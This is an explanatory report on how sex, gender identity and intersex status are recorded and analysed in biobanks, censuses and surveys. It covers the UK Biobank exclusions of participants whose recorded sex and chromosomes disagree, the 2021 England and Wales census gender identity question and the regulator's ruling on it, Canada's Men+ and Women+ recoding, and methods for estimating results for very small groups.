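*Calculating Polygenic Risk Scores (PRS) in UK Biobank*, a guide for researchers, says that a mismatch between recorded sex and chromosomes can have a real cause, but that researchers generally exclude the person because it can also mean the data are unreliable. A sample swap links one person's DNA to another person's height, diagnoses and prescriptions, which makes the record wrong for every analysis. Removing a few hundred people from a study of half a million barely reduces its statistical power.

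Because the group is so small, though, removing it also does little to improve the results. Even if all 378 mismatches in UK Biobank were sample swaps, they would make up less than a thousandth of the data, and swaps between people of the same sex would remain. The loss is much greater for trans and intersex participants, since the check may remove most of the people whose data could show whether a result applies to them.

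The argument for checking is stronger in a clinic, where a swapped sample could give a patient someone else's diagnosis. *Assessing and resolving findings of sex chromosome discordance in genetic testing* (2026), a JALM Talk interview with a genetic counsellor at Mayo Clinic, describes X and Y analysis in its introduction as essential for diagnosis and quality control. But Dusic, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Policy and laboratory practice*, object that the check can reveal to clinical staff that a patient is trans or intersex. They recommend other quality checks and test forms that ask about sex and gender separately. If a laboratory knows from the form that a patient is a trans woman, it has no reason to treat her XY result as suspicious.

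### Alternatives to removal

The simplest improvement is to compare chromosomes with sex assigned at birth. Most trans participants would then pass the check. All of Us, the US research programme described earlier, asks about birth sex and gender separately, and its report on genetic data quality has an appendix on self-reported sex assigned at birth. People with complete androgen insensitivity, like Sam in the first section, would still fail the check.

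Researchers can also check a sample's identity, ideally by comparing it with a second sample taken from the same person on another day. Retesting the same tube would not reveal that it was mislabelled. If there is no second sample, the laboratory can look at which samples it processed together. If a man and a woman in neighbouring positions both have a mismatch, their samples were probably swapped. A single mismatch among dozens of correct samples is weaker evidence of an error, especially if the person's medical record explains it.

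Another option is to keep people in analyses where their sex chromosomes do not matter. This works well for people with XXY or XYY because, as Bycroft and colleagues explain, an unusual number of sex chromosomes can spoil the readings on the X and Y but does not affect those on the other 22 pairs. It does not solve the problem of sample swaps, which affect every chromosome. The height study, however, adjusted for estimated sex, not recorded sex, so once the team had confirmed that a trans woman's sample was hers, her female record would not have affected the calculation.

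Researchers who still remove people can at least report how many they removed for each reason. *Searching for the causal effects of body mass index* separately lists 373 people with a mismatch and 471 with unusual sex chromosomes. *Phenotypic Associations With the HMOX1 GT(n) Repeat in European Populations* gives one total of 814 for both, so readers cannot tell how many were possible errors. Reporting separate counts takes little extra work, because researchers must already identify both groups to exclude them.

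### Guidance and current practice

Published advice has moved towards inclusion. Bellavance, Wang and Gagliano Taliun (2024), in *Eight quick tips for including chromosome X in genome-wide association studies*, recommend including people with unusual numbers of sex chromosomes as samples grow, possibly as separate groups. The researchers interviewed in VUMC's *Researchers probe the impact of sex and gender on human health* (2023) want future studies to include intersex and transgender people, partly to help separate the effects of chromosomes, hormones and environment. *Queering genomics* argues that current practices keep trans and intersex people from getting care based on good evidence.

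Many studies still remove people whose recorded sex and chromosomes disagree. In 2026, *Genetic architecture of sleep in a genome wide association study* excluded UK Biobank participants with this mismatch, which it described as a sign of "potential sample processing errors". It also excluded everyone with an unusual number of sex chromosomes. Another 2026 study, *X chromosome association analyses using multiple models identifies 18 genetic loci*, used PLINK 1.9 to remove mismatches. Removal was more justified there because the study tested markers on the X chromosome itself and filtered them separately for men and women. The sleep study's main analyses probably mostly concerned other chromosomes, where an extra X or Y does not spoil the data.

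### Models trained on the cleaned data

Developers use biobank data to build polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a disease or trait. If they remove people whose recorded sex and chromosomes disagree before splitting the data into training and test sets, those people affect neither the score nor its reported accuracy. Even *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, which studied how accuracy differs between people of similar ancestry, kept only participants whose recorded and estimated sex matched.

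Ackley and colleagues give the example of a risk score for prostate cancer. Trans women usually have a prostate, but those recorded as female would be missing from the test data. The developer could report high accuracy without knowing whether the score works for these women, particularly if they take hormones that affect the prostate.

The likely error is easier to estimate for men with XXY. If 2 percent of men in general develop a blood clot over some period, about 13 percent of men with XXY would, at 6.4 times the risk. A model trained without data from such men would predict a risk closer to 2 percent for them. It might account for part of the difference using data on weight or smoking, but Zhao and colleagues found that these factors and deprivation only partly explained the extra risk of disease.

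To fix the model, developers would need to put these men back in the dataset and also add the number of X and Y chromosomes as an input, because only about one man in 1,000 is in this group. Developers who already have a patient's genetic data can usually calculate that number. A model that relies on medical records would miss most of these men because they have not been diagnosed.

Removing people whose recorded sex and chromosomes disagree also makes some models look more accurate than they are. If a developer trains a model to predict sex from a scan and tests it only on the people who remain, the test leaves out many of the people whose sex depends on how it is measured.

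UK Biobank users can test for such failures, because the original release kept these participants. About 200 mismatches are enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy, though some of the errors would come from swapped samples. Limiting the test to people with a supporting diagnosis would exclude most swapped samples but leave fewer than 70 people. It would also require a list of participants who are probably trans or intersex. Ackley and colleagues rounded their counts to the nearest hundred and did not name specific intersex conditions, so that nobody could identify a participant from the results.

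## The gender identity question in the 2021 census of England and Wales

Self-report avoids the errors of guessing someone's gender, but it works only if people understand the question. In March 2021 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked about gender identity for the first time in a census of England and Wales. It later confirmed that it had recorded some people as trans who were not trans.

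### The question and its coding

The question read, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" It was voluntary and only for people aged 16 and over. Respondents could tick "Yes", or tick "No" and write in their gender identity. The form did not define gender identity or give examples of what to write.

About 262,000 people, 0.54 percent of those aged 16 and over, ticked "No". Of these, 117,775 left the write-in box blank or wrote something that ONS could not code. Another 2.9 million people (6 percent) skipped the question.

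If someone ticked "No" and wrote "man", ONS coded that person as a trans man. The Office for Statistics Regulation explains that ONS did not check the answer against the separate question "What is your sex?", because a trans man might well answer "male". As a result, ONS also coded a cisgender man as a trans man if he ticked "No" by mistake and then wrote "man". Of the people coded as trans men, 68 percent had given their sex as male. The census data alone cannot show how many of them were trans.

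### Results that looked wrong

Michael Biggs, a sociologist at the University of Oxford, thought the results implausible as soon as the ONS published them in January 2023. He is also on the board of Sex Matters, the campaign group that published *The ONS should admit its gender-identity question failed*.

Newham, in east London, had the highest share of trans people in the census, at 1.51 percent. Brighton and Hove, known for its large LGBTQ population, ranked only 20th. The University of Oxford's *Flawed census question leads to inaccurate data on gender identity* reports that Biggs checked this ranking against other sources. The referral rate to the gender clinic for under-18s was almost six times higher in Brighton and Hove than in Newham. Residents of Brighton and Hove were also four times as likely to have signed a petition to let trans people change their legal gender without a diagnosis.

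Neither comparison is conclusive, because most of the young people referred to the clinic were probably too young to be asked the census question, and many people who sign such a petition are not trans.

Among people whose main language was English, 0.4 percent were recorded as trans, compared with 2.2 percent of those who did not speak English well. People with another main language made up 10 percent of adults but 29 percent of those recorded as trans. Biggs concluded that many of them had misunderstood the question. Adults without qualifications were also three times as likely as graduates to tick "No" without giving an identity, which suggests that language was not the only difficulty.

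### The statistics office's defence

ONS (2023) accepted that these patterns were consistent with some people misreading the question, but it offered other explanations. Trans migrants may have chosen the UK for its laws and social acceptance. Someone with little English may tick "No" correctly and leave the write-in box blank because they do not know which word to write. The pattern remained after ONS adjusted for age.

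ONS also compared its total with other surveys. In England, the census figure was 0.55 percent, and the large GP Patient Survey gave 0.65 percent. The closeness of these figures is weaker support for the census than it seems, because the two questions were worded very similarly and people could have misread both. Surveys in the United States gave between 0.3 and 0.6 percent.

After the census, ONS telephoned a sample of households and repeated the questions. People recorded as trans in the census were much less likely than others to give the same answer again. ONS drew no firm conclusion, because the sample included fewer than 300 of them and some may not have wanted their family to overhear. Sex Matters objected to the second reason, finding it ridiculous that anyone could live as the opposite sex without their household knowing, but this objection does not apply to people who have not transitioned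 or told anyone.

The census could also have missed trans people. PinkNews' *ONS ‘confident’ in trans census figures after investigation into ‘overestimated’ numbers* (2023) reports that advocacy groups expected an undercount because people who are not out might fear putting their identity on an official form. If 1 percent of those who skipped the question were trans, the total would rise by 29,000. ONS said it could not tell whether its figure was too high or too low.

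### Scotland's question

Scotland held its census a year later and asked, "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?" The form defined "trans" and gave "non-binary", "trans man" and "trans woman" as examples of what to write. The question came directly after the question about sex. Among people aged 16 and over, 0.44 percent answered yes, and 16 percent of them gave no further detail, compared with 45 percent in England and Wales.

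ONS (2025) compared the two censuses by language. It classed an answer as uncertain if the person ticked "No" and left the box blank, or wrote a gender that matched their answer to the sex question.

| Main language and level of English | Trans, England and Wales (%) | Trans, Scotland (%) | Uncertain answers among those recorded as trans, England and Wales (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 60 |
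| Other, speaks English well or very well | 1.48 | 0.65 | 87 |
| Other, speaks English badly or not at all | 2.24 | 0.47 | 90 |

If people in England and Wales with another main language had been trans at the Scottish rates, the total would have been about 214,000 (0.44 percent, the same as in Scotland) instead of 262,000. Misreading by this group could therefore explain the whole difference between the two censuses. The calculation is rough because the two places have different migrant populations and the bottom row for Scotland is based on only 232 trans people.

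The near-identical rates for English speakers do not prove that they understood both questions, because the two censuses recorded different mixes of trans identities. In Scotland, 0.20 percent of people were recorded as non-binary, compared with 0.06 percent in England and Wales, where a larger share were recorded as trans men and trans women. Some non-binary people in England and Wales may have left the box blank. Others may have ticked "Yes", and people who ticked "No" by mistake may have made up for their absence from the total.

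Biggs reports in *Counting transgender people in Britain* that most of the people ONS classified as trans in England and Wales were heterosexual, while the great majority of trans people in Scotland were not.

ONS also linked part of the census to birth registrations. It found people who had ticked "No" and then written a gender that matched the sex on their birth record. This confirmed that some answers were mistakes, but the links were too incomplete to show how many.

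### Which findings survive

ONS tested its published findings by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the uncertain answers were wrong. Some findings held under every assumption: young people are more likely to be trans than older people, and trans people are more likely to be disabled and to rent their homes.

In the census of England and Wales, trans people appeared more likely than others to have no qualifications, but in Scotland's census they appeared less likely. The Office for National Statistics now advises against using the England and Wales result on qualifications, the gender identity figures for Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs, and the separate totals for trans men, trans women and non-binary people.

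The local figures are partly usable. Newham had the highest rate of trans answers, but more than 80 percent of those answers were uncertain, so its ranking means little. London as a whole, however, had the highest rate of any English region even among people whose main language was English.

### The regulator's ruling

The Office for Statistics Regulation published its *Review of statistics on gender identity* on 12 September 2024. A week earlier, ONS had asked to give up the census gender identity figures' status as accredited official statistics, the UK's mark of quality. The regulator agreed, and the figures became "official statistics in development".

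The regulator ruled that the question had not worked as intended and that misunderstanding of it, taken alone, was highly likely to have made the total too high. But nobody knew how many trans people had not answered, and other sources also gave a figure of about 1 in 200. The regulator therefore considered the national figure unlikely to be materially misleading, but it could not say the same of some detailed and local figures.

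Some critics had claimed that interest groups controlled the Office for National Statistics (ONS). *The Political Erasure of Sex* (Jones and Mackenzie, 2020) has a chapter titled "The capture of the Office for National Statistics". Biggs traced the wording of the question to a transgender campaigning organisation in 2007. The regulator found no evidence of capture, but said ONS's defensiveness had created an impression of bias. Biggs's and the regulator's findings are compatible, because statisticians can adopt a campaign group's wording without letting the group decide how they judge the results.

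Biggs says the ruling vindicated the critique. It largely did so for the question itself and the local figures, but less so for the national total, which the regulator still considered plausible.

ONS had tested the question with trans people and included it in a rehearsal with about 300,000 households, but it struggled to find people with limited English willing to take part in testing. ONS placed the question later in the form, where it best fitted the paper layout. Scottish tests found that people understood such a question better when it was next to the one about sex. The regulator admitted that it had not spotted the risk either.

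### Small errors in large groups

ONS had concentrated on whether trans people could answer correctly. For a small group, though, mistakes by everyone else can matter more. If *p* is the group's true share of the population and *e* is the share of other people who wrongly say they belong to it, then:

false share of positive answers = *e*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)]

The formula assumes that every true member answers correctly. The table applies it to a population of 1,000,000.

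| True rate (%) | Error rate among others (%) | True positives | False positives | False share of positive answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 4,000 | 1,992 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 4,000 | 19,920 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 500 | 1,999 | 80 |

In the first row, one person in 500 makes a mistake, and a third of the positive answers are false. The same error rate would barely affect a question about sex. If one man in 500 ticked "female", only about one "female" answer in 500 would be wrong, because there are about as many women as men.

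The second row resembles the census results for people with little English. If their true rate was 0.47 percent, as in Scotland, an error rate of about 1.8 percent would produce the 2.24 percent that ONS recorded, and nearly four in five of the positive answers would be false.

If half of the trans people in the first row hide their identity, the survey records 2,000 true positives and 1,992 false ones, which together make up 0.4 percent of the population. The total is almost exactly right, yet half of the people recorded as trans are not, and half of the trans population is missing. Agreement between national totals, on which ONS relied, is therefore weak evidence that individual answers are correct.

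Small pilot studies are unlikely to reveal the problem. With an error rate of 0.2 percent, a test on 500 cisgender people has a 37 percent chance of producing no mistakes.

### Asking about intersex status

The Government Statistical Service warns in its May 2026 report on sex and gender questions that a question about variations of sex characteristics could produce more false positives than true positives. It says this could make people who do have these variations even less visible and lead to poor decisions.

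The seriousness of the problem depends on how intersex is defined. Under the narrow definition, which gives a prevalence of 0.018 percent, a population of a million includes 180 intersex people. An error rate of 0.2 percent would add about 2,000 false positives, which would make up 92 percent of all positive answers. Under the broad definition, which gives a prevalence of 1.7 percent, false positives would make up only about 10 percent.

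A broad definition, however, helps only if the people it covers recognise themselves in the question. Someone with a common hormonal condition may never have thought of it as an intersex variation. Others do not know they have a condition, as was probably true of most men with XXY chromosomes in UK Biobank. A survey can therefore miss many intersex people, and also wrongly count many others as intersex.

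The US National Academies recommended in 2022 that surveys use a separate intersex question instead of adding "intersex" to the options for sex. In their suggested wording, respondents are asked whether they have had an intersex diagnosis, or were born with or naturally developed traits that do not fit standard definitions of male or female. With a separate question, an intersex woman can also answer "female" to the sex question.

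Researchers could also invite people who answer yes to name their variation, which would expose some misunderstandings. But their answers would be sensitive health information, and the Government Statistical Service says anyone asking about sex characteristics needs a clear purpose. It found no consensus on how to ask and plans interviews with intersex people before designing a question.

### Comparing the designs

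| Design | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare gender with birth sex in one question | England and Wales, 2021 | Nobody has to call themselves trans | Easy to misread |
| Ask whether someone is trans | Scotland, 2022 | Clear, if the form defines the word | Can miss people who reject the word |
| Ask sex at birth and gender separately | Australia, 2026 | Mostly familiar words | A slip in either answer can make someone look trans |
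| Add a third option to the sex question | Australia, 2021 | Takes little space | Mixes different concepts |
| Ask about intersex status separately | National Academies' advice | People can still answer "male" or "female" | Many false positives if the definition is narrow |

Scotland's phrase "trans history" is meant to include people who have transitioned and no longer call themselves trans. The Government Statistical Service says some people stop using the word "trans" once they have a Gender Recognition Certificate. When ONS tested a question about trans history, some cisgender and non-binary people disliked it.

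The two-step method, which the National Academies recommend, asks about birth sex and gender separately. The researcher then compares the answers, so respondents do not have to compare two abstract ideas. People can still tick the wrong box. If one person in 1,000 does so on each question, about one in 500 will wrongly appear to be trans, the same error rate as in the first row of the arithmetic table. An online form can show people both answers and ask them to confirm, which would catch accidental ticks but not answers based on a misunderstanding of the question.

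Canada compared answers about sex and gender in its 2021 census, and the ONS reports that they differed for 0.33 percent of the population. This is lower than the figure for England and Wales, which may reflect fewer mistakes, a different population, or both. Most of Canada's tables place non-binary people in two broader gender groups. New Zealand's 2023 census put its gender question directly before its sex question, and the form about everyone in a dwelling asked for gender but not sex.

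Australia has tried two of the designs. Its 2021 census offered "non-binary sex" as a third answer. According to SBS's *The new gender and sexuality questions you could be asked*, the country's statistics bureau later acknowledged that people had understood this option in different ways. An intersex person might have chosen it to describe their body, and a non-binary person to describe their identity.

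In its August 2026 census, Australia asked for sex recorded at birth, and separately asked people aged 16 and over for their gender. McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* that the options were man, woman, non-binary, another term and "prefer not to answer". The government had dropped the new questions two years earlier as "divisive", but later reversed that decision.

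The census had no question on variations of sex characteristics, which LGBTIQ+ Health Australia's *2026 census information hub* calls a significant omission. The hub also says the statistics bureau advised anyone uncomfortable with the question on birth sex to choose "Another term". That answer may therefore come from an intersex person or from a trans person who did not want to disclose their birth sex, so it cannot be used to count either group.

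Scotland's wording has the best evidence here for surveys that include many people with limited English, because its results varied much less with language. The two-step method is more useful when a researcher also needs to know sex at birth, but it still needs testing on people who are not trans.

### Sex as the default, and the plans for 2031

The census dispute supports one part of Alice Sullivan's argument that public bodies should record sex by default. UK censuses have asked about sex since 1801, and most people find the question easy. According to Personnel Today, Sullivan's review recommends routinely recording sex, age and ethnic group in administrative data. Sullivan argues that "acknowledging sex does not erase gender identity or vice versa".

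The sex question has not always had a clear meaning. Murray Blackburn Mackenzie's *Sex and the Census* (2018) reviewed the UK censuses since 2001 and found it unclear whether they had measured birth sex, legal sex or gender identity. Scotland's census office said it had never defined "sex". This ambiguity weakens the claim that old and new figures measure exactly the same thing, though trans people are too few to change national totals much. It also supports Sullivan's call for a clear definition.

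Another difficulty is that trans people may answer according to their gender whatever the guidance says, as the regulator noted in its interim report. A column for birth sex would then be accurate for nearly everyone but least reliable for people whose birth sex and gender differ. Critics of the review also object to its likely effect on trans people's rights, and better measurement would not resolve that objection.

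In March, a Home Office minister told Parliament in a written reply that departments were still considering the recommendations (Jones, 2026, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*). In October, the Government Statistical Service published the UK's first harmonised standard for sex, a recommended way for public bodies to ask about it. The standard covers both biological and certificated sex, as defined in the first section.

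Because the work was urgent, the team had not tested the new questions with people who speak little English, people with learning difficulties, or intersex people who may have corrected their birth certificates. It recognises that this testing is needed and expects to finish an updated version in summer 2027. Leaving out people who speak little English repeats a weakness in the testing of the 2021 question, although "sex" is probably a more familiar word than "gender identity".

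The UK currently has no standard for gender identity. The Government Statistical Service has withdrawn the previous standard, which used the 2021 census question. Its team expects to finish researching a replacement in spring 2027, before a quantitative review and approval.

That leaves limited time before the next census of England and Wales, in 2031. ONS has sorted the proposed topics into five groups, ranging from those it will cover with a census question to those it will not pursue. It will do more development work before finalising the list.

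### Using the answers as ground truth

Machine-learning researchers often treat self-reported labels as *ground truth*, the correct answers they test a system against. If some of the labels are false positives, the test can hide a failure. Suppose a system makes errors on 30 percent of trans people and 2 percent of everyone else. If a third of the people labelled trans are not, the measured error rate for the group falls to about 21 percent. If five in six are not, it falls to about 7 percent, and an auditor may conclude that the system has only a minor problem.

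False labels can also make groups appear to differ when they do not. Many of the people wrongly recorded as trans in the census had limited English. A speech recogniser that works badly for people with foreign accents could therefore appear to discriminate against trans people, even if it worked equally well for trans and cisgender speakers with the same accent.

Biggs describes a possible case from medicine, a study based on the GP Patient Survey which reported that trans people had three times the average risk of dementia. People with dementia may be more likely to misread a question. If 2 percent of them wrongly answered that they were trans, compared with 0.2 percent of other people, dementia would appear about four times as common among trans people even with no real link. These error rates are invented and do not disprove the finding, but mistakes alone could produce a result of that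 size.

Researchers limited to existing data can run their analysis twice, once on everyone recorded as trans and once on those whose other answers clearly support the label. If the results differ widely, the labels are probably not good enough. ONS provided tables for a similar comparison. The stricter group should not simply replace the larger one, since only 32 percent of the people recorded as trans in England and Wales gave a clear answer by ONS's criteria. For example, it would exclude a trans man who answered "male" to the sex question and wrote "man" as his gender identity.

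Researchers who collect new data should ask a sample of the people who give the rare answer how they understood the question, and should record blank write-in boxes separately from completed ones. They also need to test the question on many people outside the group, including those most likely to find it confusing. Intersex, narrowly defined, is so rare that even an error rate of one in 5,000 would make about half of the positive labels wrong.

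## Analysing groups too small to report separately

A group can be too small to analyse even if every label is correct. Statistics Canada faced this problem in 2022, when Canada became the first country to publish census data on trans and non-binary people. *A Safe and Inclusive Approach to Disseminating Statistical Information* (Girard and Ménard, 2025) describes the agency's solution. In the 2021 census, 0.19 percent of people aged 15 and over in private households were trans men or trans women, and 0.14 percent were non-binary, or 41,355 people according to conference slides of the same title (Girard and Ménard, 2024).

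That is more than enough for a national table, but the agency also publishes tables for small areas, where many cells would contain only one or two non-binary people.

### Men+ and Women+

Statistics Canada's detailed tables use two categories. "Men+" contains all men, cisgender and trans, and some non-binary people. "Women+" contains all women and the remaining non-binary people. The plus sign stands for the non-binary people in each category, according to the agency's *2021 Census gender note* (2022). The agency publishes separate figures for non-binary people only for larger areas, according to its *Filling the gaps* (2022).

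The procedure has three steps:

1. If someone did not answer the gender question, estimate the missing answer as man, woman or non-binary.
2. Put all men in Men+ and all women in Women+.
3. Assign each non-binary record to Men+ or Women+ at random. The chance of each can match the proportions of men and women in the area.

Girard and Ménard give an invented example of a region with 40 men, 75 women and three non-binary people. Each non-binary record has a 40 in 115 chance (34.8 percent) of being assigned to Men+. In their run, two were assigned to Men+ and one to Women+, so the published table would show 42 Men+ and 76 Women+.

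Only the first step is imputation, because it fills in missing answers. The people in the third step gave valid answers, which the agency recodes to protect confidentiality, not to improve the data. The random draw does not estimate which gender they "really" are. Statisticians can use the same software for both steps, and some users confused the two, so the agency published instructions to impute first and recode afterwards.

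Sex at birth would predict fairly well how a non-binary person would have answered a question with only two options. Girard and Ménard accept that using it would make statistical sense, but advise against it as less prudent and less respectful. The agency would be sorting non-binary people by a characteristic they had said did not define their gender. Anyone who found a non-binary person's record could also read their birth sex from the assigned category, which a random assignment would not reveal.

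### What the recoding protects and hides

Deleting only the non-binary count from a table would not protect anyone, because a reader could recover it by subtracting the men and women from the total. Statisticians normally prevent this by also deleting a second number, which makes the table less useful. Men+ and Women+ add up to the total and neither is small, so neither has to be deleted.

The recoding barely affects the figures for men and women, because non-binary people make up about 0.14 percent of each category. If 20 percent of them were unemployed, compared with 6 percent of men, including them would raise the rate for Men+ by only 0.02 percentage points. Nobody could therefore detect their much higher unemployment from the published rate.

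Randomly reassigning non-binary people to the combined categories works this well only because the group is tiny. In a survey of LGBTQ people where they made up a fifth of each combined category, it could shrink the measured gap between men and women by a fifth.

The plus sign can also get lost. Statistics Canada recommends "Men+" and "Women+" in charts but plain "men" and "women" in the text of its publications, for readability. If a developer copied the figures into another dataset under the shorter names, the labels would no longer show that some of the people counted as men are non-binary.

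Quebec's statistics institute, ISQ, also distributes non-binary people at random when it cannot publish separate figures, to keep their data in its analyses. Girard and Ménard acknowledge that some people find the Canadian approach too restrictive and others want more caution. They think the agency may relax it, as it did with figures on same-sex couples.

### Unemployment figures

Statistics Canada considered adding a non-binary category to its monthly unemployment figures but decided the group was too small. Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reports this from a December 2025 federal briefing note obtained by the news service Blacklock's Reporter. The note cited confidentiality and data quality as the reasons. A year later, the highlights of Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026) still gave unemployment rates only for men and women.

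The survey covers about 65,000 households a month. If each has two people aged 15 or over, about 180 respondents would be non-binary. If 120 of them were working or looking for work, and 12 of those were unemployed, the estimated unemployment rate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 17 percent. A monthly figure for non-binary people could not show a change as small as the 0.3 percentage-point fall in Canada's overall rate in November 2026.

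The case against an annual figure is weaker. Households stay in the survey for six months, so if a sixth of them are replaced each month, a year of data covers about 2.8 times as many households as a single month. That would give about 340 non-binary people in the labour force and, at the same 10 percent rate, an interval of about 7 to 14 percent. The agency could publish a national figure without breaking it down by province or age, which would also limit the risk to confidentiality.

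### Fourteen people in a test set

A machine-learning developer faces the same problem. A test set of 10,000 people with the same proportions as the Canadian census would contain about 14 non-binary people, though the number could easily be 7 or 22 by chance. If a model makes errors on three of the 14, its estimated error rate for the group is 21 percent.

The usual formula for a 95 percent interval works badly with so few people. Here it gives a range from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to 43 percent. The Wilson interval is more reliable for small samples. If *p* is the observed error rate, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96, then:

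interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For three errors in 14, this gives an error rate of roughly 8 to 48 percent. The model might be only slightly worse for non-binary people than for everyone else, or it might fail on nearly half of them.

With no errors in 14, the interval still runs from 0 to about 22 percent, so even a perfect score would not be reassuring. The calculation also assumes that all 14 labels are correct, but self-reported data can include false positives.

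### How large a targeted sample should be

Before recruiting more people, a developer needs to decide how small a gap the test should be able to detect. Suppose the model's error rate for everyone else is 5 percent, measured on so many people that its uncertainty is negligible. If *p*₀ is that rate and *p*₁ is the true rate for non-binary people, the approximate number of non-binary people needed is:

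*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap.

| True error rate for non-binary people (%) | Gap (points) | Non-binary people needed | Size of a random sample containing that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 53 | 38,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 185 | 132,000 |
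| 7 | 2 | 1,030 | 736,000 |

Exact tests require somewhat more people, especially in the first row. Detecting even a 20-point gap would require about 20 non-binary people, more than the 14 in the original test set.

Recruiting 185 non-binary people directly is far more practical than enlarging a general sample to 132,000 people to include as many. These 185 people would make up nearly 2 percent of a test set of 10,000, so the developer should reduce their weight to 0.14 percent, their share of the general population, when calculating the overall error rate.

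### Comparing the options

| Option | Bias | Variance | Privacy | The people concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude records | Usually tiny overall, but no result for the group | Almost unchanged overall | No small group in the results | Their answers do not count |
| Merge into "other" | Mixes groups that may differ | Lower than for each group alone | Some protection, though "other" may still be small | Many dislike the label |
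| Merge with women | Large for the group if its results differ from women's | Low | Group hidden | Misgenders them |
| Reassign at random | Slightly shrinks the gap between men and women | Slightly higher | Group and birth sex hidden | Included but invisible |
| Oversample | Low if the recruits are typical | Much lower | More sensitive records to protect | Visible, but more of them must take part |
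| Pool years | Hides change over time | Lower | Fewer very small cells | Visible after a delay |
| Borrow strength across groups | Pulls the group towards the average | Lower | Small cells still need protection | Visible, but differences may look too small |
| Review individual errors | Gives no rate, and cases may be unusual | Cannot be calculated | Reviewers see personal data | Someone examines what went wrong |

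No option is best on every criterion. Random reassignment suits a detailed public table about men and women, but it is useless for testing whether a model performs poorly for non-binary people. A targeted sample is usually best for that test if enough people are willing to take part.

### Merging categories and pooling years

Surveys often merge small groups into a single answer, "other". *Who Identifies Outside the Gender Binary in Online Surveys?* (Albaugh, Loewen and colleagues, 2021) compared two rounds of the Canadian Election Study. In 2019, respondents could choose "man", "woman" or "other", which included "trans" and "non-binary" among its examples. In 2021, they could choose "non-binary", and a separate question asked whether they were transgender.

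In 2019, 291 of 37,822 people (0.8 percent) chose "other". In 2021, 107 of 22,328 (0.5 percent) were in the non-binary group. The paper concludes that the 2019 question inflated the number of non-binary people because some trans men and women also chose "other". The raw percentages fit this explanation, but both round to 0.3 percent after weighting. Better evidence is that the "other" group of 2019 differed from the non-binary group of 2021 in age, sexual identity, and attitudes towards lesbians and gay men.

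Combining the two rounds would give 398 people, but an unknown number of them would be trans men and women. The team instead planned to estimate how the 2019 respondents would have answered the 2021 questions. This makes the categories comparable, but it adds imputed labels to self-reported ones.

The unemployment survey has a similar break. According to Statistics Canada's *Guide to the Labour Force Survey* (2025), before the survey began asking in 2022 about gender and sex at birth, interviewers recorded each person's sex based on how that person presented. Pooling data from before and after the change would mix perceived gender with self-reports.

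Merging non-binary people with women has a different rationale. Kennedy, Khanna and colleagues (2020) explain in *He, she, they* that non-binary people may face disadvantages similar to women's because they do not benefit from being seen as traditionally masculine. A researcher could call the combined group "not male". But merging the groups assumes that non-binary people's experiences resemble women's, and researchers cannot use the merged results to test that assumption.

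### Borrowing strength from other groups

Some statistical models estimate a small group's result partly from its own data and partly from everyone else's. The smaller the group, the more weight the model gives to the other data. Statistics Canada already produces estimates of this general kind from its unemployment survey and has also enlarged the sample, as Pantel and Camara describe in *Labour Force Survey initiatives under Statistics Canada's Disaggregated Data Action Plan*.

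In a simple version, the model treats the average error rate as if it were evidence from a certain number of extra people. Suppose the average is 5 percent and counts as 30 people, which adds 1.5 errors. For the 14 non-binary people in the test set, the estimate becomes:

(3 + 1.5) ÷ (14 + 30) = 10.2 percent

If the developer had tested 200 non-binary people and found 43 errors, the raw rate would again be about 21 percent, but the model would lower it only to 19.3 percent.

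The lower estimate for the 14 people may well be closer to the truth if groups usually have similar error rates, because a very high rate in a tiny sample is often partly bad luck. But if the model does fail on a fifth of non-binary people, borrowing strength makes the error rate look half as large as it is. A developer who uses this method should publish the raw counts beside the estimate and explain how much weight the other groups received. Otherwise, a reader could mistake the assumption that groups have similar error rates for a finding.

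### Reading the errors

Three errors are too few for a precise rate, but one person can study all three in an afternoon. A speech recogniser that fails on three non-binary speakers because of background noise has a different problem from one that replaces "they" with "he" each time. The researchers at Rush learned more from reading nine contradictory medical files than from counting them.

A developer who suspects a cause can confirm it with a controlled test. If the suspected cause is how the system handles pronouns, template tests like those described earlier could confirm it without identifying any more non-binary people, though they would not measure how often users encounter the problem.

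### Weighting a survey to a census that records only sex

Survey researchers often give some respondents more weight to make the sample match the population. If women are more likely than men to answer a survey, each man's answers count for slightly more. Weighting becomes difficult when the survey offers three answers to a question about gender but the census counts only males and females, as in the United States.

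Kennedy and colleagues compare ways to match survey data on gender to census data on sex. Researchers can remove non-binary respondents, assign each of them a sex, or use an assumed share of non-binary people to divide the census population into three genders.

Suppose 600 women, 390 men and 10 non-binary people answer a survey, and the census population is half female and half male. The last row of the table assumes that 1 percent of the population is non-binary, and that the census counts half of them as female and half as male.

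| Method | Weight of each woman | Weight of each man | Weight of each non-binary person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 0.825 | 1.269 | 0 |
| Merge with women | 0.820 | 1.282 | 0.820 |
| Divide the population | 0.825 | 1.269 | 1 |

The methods give men and women almost the same weights. The main difference is whether the 10 non-binary people count.

Kennedy and colleagues object to assigning each non-binary respondent a sex, even if the researcher only wants to predict how the person would have answered the census. These respondents have explicitly rejected both categories, and other users of the data may read the assigned sex as their gender. Dividing the population avoids this problem because it changes totals without labelling individuals. But in a very small population, a category may contain only one person, and dividing it again means guessing that person's gender.

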